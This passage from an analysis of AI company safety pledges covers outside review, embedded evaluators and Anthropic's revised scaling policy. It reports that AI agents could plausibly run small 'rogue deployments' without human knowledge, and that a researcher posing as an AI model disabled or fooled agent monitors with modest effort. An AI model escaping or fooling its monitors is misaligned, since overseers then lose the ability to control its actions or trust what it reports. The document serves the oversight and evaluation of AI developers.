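- The report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research.
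- The redactions are so heavy that readers of the public version can't meaningfully judge the conclusions.

The first condition depends on the same disputed judgement about doubling the rate of progress, so Anthropic helps decide whether an outsider must check its judgement. Anthropic's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that the second condition holds. The Trust can also request a review at any time. Williams and Freund call the conditions narrow and say that Anthropic will in the meantime "effectively be grading its own homework".

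The review itself would be strong. Reviewers would see a nearly unredacted report and could publish their criticisms, including any of the redactions. They couldn't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic would ask for their comments within 30 days.

Anthropic has also invited outside reviews that its policy doesn't require. METR reviewed the section on automated research in both 2026 reports, and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is reviewing the August chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic could stop inviting such reviews without breaking its policy, as long as the two conditions didn't hold and the Trust didn't ask for one.

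### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is the broadest outside assessment so far. For the report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It adds that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

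A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of an AI model and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, the nearest equivalent of a model's written reasoning. A reviewer who read only Anthropic's description of its monitoring could hardly have discovered either fact.

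METR assessed danger, not whether the companies had kept their promises. But its method would suit many pledges, because METR examined a fixed period, February and March 2026, instead of waiting for a company to release a model. An evaluator could check a promised safeguard during the same visits.

### The embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months and can follow a model through training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack arose much earlier in development.

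On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that Anthropic followed its safety practices and commitments, and report incidents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise. But "employee-like" is imprecise, because an engineer who trains models can see far more than a salesperson can.

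Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the company's first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or, generally, the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its own practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

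OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It is investigating whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them under control.
- **METR** is running two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
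- **Transluce** has a six-week pilot to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** is analysing models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish what it finds.

These projects are useful, but OpenAI has not given the evaluators the access that Altman promised. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. By contrast, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

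OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The lack of standards is a fair explanation for a cautious start, but there were also no standards when Altman made his promise in September.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's September pledge. He notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. The programme may well satisfy the accord, which is the weaker promise. A company with several overlapping pledges can report against the easiest one, so anyone judging whether it kept them should start from the original wording of each.

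The right to publish matters as much as access. In its November report on the speed of Anthropic's research, METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. That project was separate from the embedded programme, but the same conflict will arise whenever the best evidence for a verdict is also a trade secret. METR sensibly listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Apollo has secured a similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI.

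### Watchdogs and regulators

Outside watchdogs can judge a company without its permission. Groups such as The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute can publish a failing grade, and Mowshowitz could compare OpenAI's programme with Altman's promise because both were public. But a watchdog that reads only public documents can't tell whether a monitor works. Watchdogs are therefore most useful for checking pledges to publish something, or to do something that outsiders can see.

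A regulator can be independent of a company and still have access to its information, if the law gives the regulator enough power and staff. Even then, the company may withhold information, as California's Attorney General says OpenAI did when it answered his subpoena. Under Illinois's yearly audit rule, the auditor will work under contract, but the company won't be allowed to cancel the audit over findings it dislikes.

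Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. But bank supervisors have legal authority, while Anthropic invited METR and can end the arrangement. Gyges makes this point, and Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect.

### A second opinion on "broadly achieved"

In October 2026, Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved" its goal of simulating a highly secure research environment, although it had put little work into the matching physical controls. Each kind of judge would need something different to confirm or reject that claim.

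An internal auditor would need the original plan, the inventory of controls and access to the prototypes. The auditor could probably decide within days whether the pledge was kept, but the public might never learn the result. The contractor who does Anthropic's yearly review would have an easier task, but the result would be less useful because the contractor would probably check only that Anthropic had kept a Roadmap and reported on its goals. Anthropic did both, so it could pass even if the prototypes were worthless.

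METR's embedded team could in principle inspect the prototype and ask engineers what they left out. It might need help from a security firm, since its expertise is in testing AI models. A watchdog has only the log entry, so it can't tell how large the gap in physical security is. A regulator could demand the documents, but would first need a legal reason, such as evidence that the claim misled the public.

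All of them would also need to know how much of the project Anthropic had to finish. Anthropic could have settled this at the start with a promise like this one:

> By 1 March, the company will give the evaluator a list of the controls that the prototype must include. The evaluator will inspect the prototype on 30 September and publish a verdict of "met", "partly met" or "missed" within 14 days. The company may not edit the verdict.

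The list could stay secret, because the public needs only the verdict and the name of the organisation that gave it.

### Objections to outside judges

Few people can do this work. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack. They spent six days on site and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. These details come from *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. More access would not have helped much without more staff or time.

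Companies could help by promising regular work to new reviewers. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to working with such organisations, which would show them there is demand. Many pledges can also be checked without rare experts. An accountant can check whether a filter passed its daily test on every platform, leaving METR's researchers to examine whether a model could fool its monitors.

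Outsiders also create security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can limit these risks by recording which files reviewers open, restricting each person's access and keeping the most sensitive documents in a controlled room. Anthropic requires METR's embedded team not to share its work with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Banks and cloud companies already let outsiders review their security, and such reviews can uncover weaknesses.

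The hardest objection to answer is that evaluators depend on the companies they judge. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but companies have given it access and free use of their models. Gyges quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. An evaluator that offends a company may also lose the access it needs to do its work.

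METR has still published uncomfortable conclusions, as it did about Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is good evidence of candour, but published conclusions don't reveal what an evaluator might leave out to keep its relationship with a company. Someone other than the company, perhaps a regulator or a jointly funded body, should therefore choose the evaluator. Until then, companies could at least promise access for a fixed term and publish their reasons if they end it early.

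## What fixed targets cost, and designs that keep them adjustable

An outside judge can establish that a company missed its target, but by then the target may no longer have been worth meeting. Suppose a company promises two years of work on one kind of security and learns after a year that another kind matters more. It must then either spend the second year on less important work or break a public promise. Anthropic faced a much larger version of this problem in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause.

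### From the old policy to version 3.0

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model had a certain dangerous ability and the matching level wasn't in place, Anthropic had to pause. The policy defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail. Anthropic says it deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them when it knew more about the models that would need them.

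The pledge always had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace through its versions. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, it could lower its safeguards whenever a rival reached, or was about to reach, one of the pledge's thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would then have to make a serious case to the US government for regulating the risk.

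The table, based on their comparison, shows what changed.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, unless the escape clause applies | No general duty to pause |
| Starting point for future safeguards | High, and lower if rivals don't match them | Lower, and higher if rivals do more or Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Security against theft by states | Part of ASL-4 | A recommendation to the whole industry |
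| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must argue in writing that it has made the risks acceptable | No separate threshold |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required |

In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it couldn't maintain even the protections it still promises unconditionally.

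### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, had worked with METR in 2023 on the basic idea behind such policies. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change a month later. He published his defence of it the day the new policy came out, and it is the most detailed case against rigid pledges by someone who has had to work under one. He speaks for himself, not the company. He designed the policy he is defending and helped inspire the one it replaced, and outsiders can't check most of his evidence.

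Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a main aim of these policies. He wanted them to make companies build safeguards sooner, to test practices that laws could later require, and to create agreement about the risks. He thinks rigid pledges often work against those aims, for four reasons:

- A commitment helps only if the people who wrote it foresaw the future well.
- A target that nobody can reach creates no urgency.
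- If admitting a danger brings a heavy penalty, staff feel pressure to conclude that the danger isn't there.
- People who find a rule unreasonable tend to satisfy its wording and lose sight of its purpose.

### Promises about an unknown future

The old policy assumed that tests would show fairly clearly when a model became dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, Karnofsky said the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, and more powerful models are available before longer studies end. Karnofsky expects this zone to last a long time. He thinks a company that paused alone during it would look alarmist and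 help its rivals raise money and recruit.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a pledge has a 60% chance of still being right when it comes due, in which case keeping it gains 10 points of safety, and a 40% chance of being wrong, in which case keeping it loses 20. A company that can't change the pledge should expect:

(0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 20) = −2

Now suppose the company can change it. It always drops a wrong pledge, at a cost of 5 points in lost trust and wasted work, but it also drops a right one a third of the time, because keeping it has become expensive. For simplicity, dropping a right pledge scores zero:

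(0.6 × 2/3 × 10) − (0.4 × 5) = +2

The flexible pledge does better. If the company instead drops four out of five right pledges, the result falls to −0.8, which is still better than being unable to change the pledge but worse than never having made it, which scores zero. Karnofsky's first reason is therefore sound, but with these numbers a flexible pledge is worth making only if the company keeps more than a third of the pledges that are still right. Karnofsky believes that many people at Anthropic are genuinely trying to reduce risk. Mowshowitz objects on thezvi that outsiders can only take this on trust.

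Williams and Freund also argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted others to act. Karnofsky discounts this benefit. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, and says he has a private document describing them, but he has little confidence that he could define them precisely enough for a commitment. That is a reason not to make them binding, but it isn't much of a reason to keep them private, because outsiders could use even a rough list to question Anthropic when one of the circumstances seemed to have arisen. Mowshowitz sympathises with not knowing every red line in advance, but considers it a bad sign if a company can't state any.

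### Jailbreaks, security and ASL-4

Karnofsky's best example of a useful target is protection against jailbreaks that would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Besides building the filters, Anthropic's staff had to fit them into live products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who could have an exemption, and make sure that partners who sold the models ran the filters too. These jobs belonged to different departments with other priorities. Because Anthropic's policy made the goal public and leadership supported it, anyone who put it at risk could expect objections. Karnofsky believes the company would not have reached the same standard without something very like the policy, though he is unsure that the goal deserved so much effort.

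The success was less complete than he knew when he wrote, because the filters had been off for months on the platforms Anthropic's contractors used and the company hadn't yet noticed. A target can get several departments to build a safeguard without ensuring that anyone checks that it is on.

The policy had mixed effects on Anthropic's security. It led the company to hire more security staff and to limit how fast data can leave its network, which makes large files such as model weights harder to steal. Karnofsky considers the limits a reasonable bet, but he worries that the emphasis on weights, which he had encouraged, drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

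The target that failed was ASL-4, which people generally understood to require protection against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might need it within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to get there in that time without pausing for perhaps years or slowing the company almost as much. Staff could try measures that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope the models wouldn't need ASL-4 until later. The urgency that had produced ASL-3 disappeared. Karnofsky compares this to running five kilometres, where someone trying to beat their own best time will run faster than if they were trying for a world record.

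Karnofsky's evidence is persuasive about unreachable targets, but ASL-4 was also undefined. Staff had no list of controls to build and no date to build them by, yet they faced a frightening penalty for being late. The jailbreak target was far more specific, and it worked. The evidence therefore counts against vague pledges at least as much as rigid ones. It supports setting defined goals that a team can reach in a year or so, which is roughly what the Roadmap contains.

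Karnofsky admits that such goals may not work as well without the threat of a pause. He thinks the old policy was effective mostly because everyone knew that leadership had publicly backed a goal, but his one clear example of success comes from when the threat existed.

### The pressure to stay below a threshold

Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to pause or slow down if it concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

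The public log gives his account some support. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. It added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic supplemented these assessments with a published report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0.

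Karnofsky would say that Anthropic removed a rule that was distorting its judgement. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers describe the wider retreat from pause pledges as a "moving goalpost". The dates fit both descriptions. Anthropic had been working on the rewrite for about a year, so it didn't come up with the change to help Opus 4.6, but it did remove the threshold just as its models were getting close to it.

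Mowshowitz repeats another commentator's harsher argument that if Anthropic doesn't trust itself to measure the abilities that might trigger a pause, its experiment in governing itself has failed. A less drastic conclusion is that Anthropic could have kept the penalty and let an outside judge decide when it applied. The pressure exists because the company that takes the measurement also bears the penalty, and an outsider would have less reason to avoid an unwelcome result. But an outsider would face the same ambiguous tests. If nobody can say with confidence whether a model has crossed a line, a pause rule that depends on the answer will either penalize the company unfairly or let a dangerous model through. While the tests are this poor, a lighter penalty probably does produce more candid reports.

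### The wording and the purpose

Karnofsky's worry that staff will satisfy the wording of an unreasonable rule is a version of Goodhart's law, and his evidence for it is the weakest of the four. He gives no example of people at Anthropic knowingly doing this. His closest example is confusion over what ASL-3 security required. Some staff thought it had to stop even skilled technical employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others thought it didn't cover theft by such employees. Karnofsky considers the stricter reading unrealistic in the time available, and says Anthropic would probably meet the looser one even without its new limits on outgoing data.

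Anthropic changed the written rule in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. A footnote had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and called this a minor revision. Changing the rule publicly was better than pretending to meet it. But Anthropic gave no reason in the summary on its updates page and referred readers to a longer changelog, so a casual reader could easily have missed that the standard had become much easier to meet.

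Making a goal more flexible doesn't solve the problem Karnofsky describes, because staff can still lose sight of its purpose, and they can now also change its wording.

### What the critics think Anthropic gave up

Williams and Freund think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because such a release would no longer break a famous promise. They worry less than some critics, partly because they already doubted that the company would ever pause. They consider three options. Anthropic could have honoured the pledge, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the pledge but used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge openly and offer something else. They prefer the third option, though they note that Anthropic had let people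 believe the pledge was firmer than it was, and lost some of their trust as a result.

Mowshowitz thinks the most important loss is a requirement that had to be met before release. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that a model is safe, but Anthropic will judge the strength of its own argument, and he doubts a company will ever find its own argument too weak when enough money is at stake. The old levels were supposed to bind the company, or at least make it admit when it had dropped a commitment. He also fears that Anthropic will lose the practical ability to pause if it has no duty to maintain it. Anthropic partly shares the first concern, and writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

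Williams and Freund also feared that rivals would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything like a Risk Report in return. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had already "undermined safety frameworks across the board". That overstates Anthropic's role, because xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened parts of their frameworks before version 3.0 appeared, though Anthropic may have made further retreats more respectable. The institute wants Anthropic to restore the pledge.

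Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether those unexplained changes were improvements or retreats, and they cite version 3.0 as proof that companies can revise their frameworks more openly. Because Anthropic gave its reasons, critics of the decision can dispute each one instead of guessing.

### Ways to let a promise bend

Karnofsky wants good policies to be hard to change for bad reasons, without making all policies hard to change. Several designs try to do this.

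**Comply or explain** keeps the standard in place but lets a company depart from it if it publishes its reasons. British rules for listed companies have worked this way for decades. A firm can let its chief executive also chair the board, for instance, but it has to say why. Anthropic's Risk Reports must similarly discuss the gaps between the company's safeguards and its recommendations for the industry. Karnofsky gives some evidence that having to explain affects what staff do. After Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, colleagues often reminded staff who considered loosening a filter that they would have to justify the change in the next update.

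The weakness is that a company can find an explanation for anything. METR's original 2023 proposal was much stricter. A developer that continued because its rivals were careless would have had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks that language was too strong. A middle course would require the company to state what it did instead, what risk remains and who approved the decision.

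**A change log with reasons** is more useful when the reasons are specific enough to check. Anthropic keeps one for its policy, with marked-up copies of several revisions but not of the largest, version 3.0. In 2024 it said it was testing less often because the short interval led to rushed work, a claim that later tests could support or contradict. In May and July 2026 it changed two thresholds and gave the same reason for both, that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". That reason could be given for almost any change. A useful entry would name a model or a case that the old wording got wrong.

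**Notice before weakening** a pledge gives outsiders time to object. SB 53 instead lets a company publish a change up to 30 days after making it. Version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced it, although Karnofsky had been working towards it for a year and had shown people drafts privately. Sixty days' public notice would have added little to that year. A notice rule would need an exception for emergencies, such as a safeguard that turns out to create a security hole, and the company would then have to publish an explanation within a week. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) has a rule against weakening goals merely because the company can't meet them, but outsiders could check a notice rule much more easily because it doesn't depend on the company's motives.

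**A conditional trigger** makes a costly promise depend on what others do. Anthropic has adopted commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following its recommendations too. This answers the fear of falling behind, but Karnofsky concedes that it is very hard to know what safeguards rivals have. The condition should therefore be something the public can see:

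> When auditors have confirmed that three of the company's five largest rivals protect their model weights against theft by states, the company will reach the same standard within 12 months.

The first company gives up little by making such a promise, and the promise becomes more valuable as others copy it. But it may never come into force. Anthropic describes the problem as one of collective action, in which everyone would do better by moving together. Karnofsky doubts that this fits the current race, because he thinks some rivals would welcome another company's pause as a chance to get ahead. If he is right, five companies could all make this promise and wait indefinitely for its conditions to be met.

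**A range** replaces a single date or number with two. A company might give itself a 50% chance of finishing a project by May and a 90% chance of finishing by September. One late project wouldn't show whether the company's estimates were honest, but the results of ten projects would be a test. If the estimates were right and the projects independent, about nine should finish by their 90% dates, and the chance of seven or fewer doing so would be only about 7%. For a safeguard that is already running, the lower figure should be a firm minimum, because staff will otherwise treat the easy end of the range as the target.

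**An expiry date with forced renewal** makes revision normal. The company makes a pledge for, say, a year, and must publish a decision on the last day to renew, change or drop it. Without that duty, expired pledges would vanish, as many corporate climate targets did. Karnofsky complains that people treated Anthropic's first policy as sacred when he had always expected to revise it. If Anthropic had put an expiry date on the policy in September 2023, readers would have expected revisions too, and fewer would have felt deceived.

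Anthropic combines **firm process duties with soft outcome goals**. It must publish Risk Reports on schedule and maintain a Roadmap, but it may miss the Roadmap's goals. This is sensible because a company has far more control over its reports than over its research results. However, Anthropic can also change the duties. Karnofsky rejects the complaint that the company can revise its policy at any time, pointing out that version 3.0 took a year of hard work. But four more versions followed in less than five months, and some changed the reporting duties. Those duties would be firmer if Anthropic had to give notice before loosening them, and the goals could stay as easy to change as they are now.

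### One missed goal under three designs

Anthropic's retired alignment goal, due on 1 October 2026, is a good test of these designs. On 19 October Anthropic disclosed that its red-teaming had fallen short of the plan and that it no longer routinely checked its training data against Claude's Constitution. The table compares this disclosure with what three other rules would have required.

| Rule | What Anthropic would have had to publish | What the public would have learned |
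|---|---|---|
| Change log with reasons (the actual case) | An entry, with no fixed deadline | Both shortfalls, 18 days after the target date, but not when the check stopped |
| Comply or explain | On 1 October, each part it had not met, its reasons and any substitute | That Anthropic itself counted these parts as unmet, and what it was doing instead |
| 60 days' notice before weakening | A warning before it stopped the regular check | That the check was about to end, while it was still running |
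| Expiry with forced renewal | By 1 October, a new alignment goal or a statement that there would be none | What would replace the goal, or that nothing would for now |

Only the notice rule could easily have changed what happened to the check. Researchers could have asked Anthropic to plant some bad examples in a sample of training data and see whether the check found them. If it did, its clean results would have been some evidence that the data was clean, and if it didn't, Anthropic would have had a better reason to stop running it. The rule would also have kept a check that may have been useless running for two more months. It would have done nothing about the red-teaming, because companies don't announce 60 days in advance that they will fall short.

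Comply or explain suits that case better than an expiry date. Anthropic would have had to say how much red-teaming it had planned and how much it had done, and the original goal would have remained in place until the company met it or openly withdrew it. An expiry date would have revealed less about past progress, since a company can announce a new goal without discussing the old one. But it would have set a deadline for deciding what came next, which Anthropic still hadn't announced in late November.
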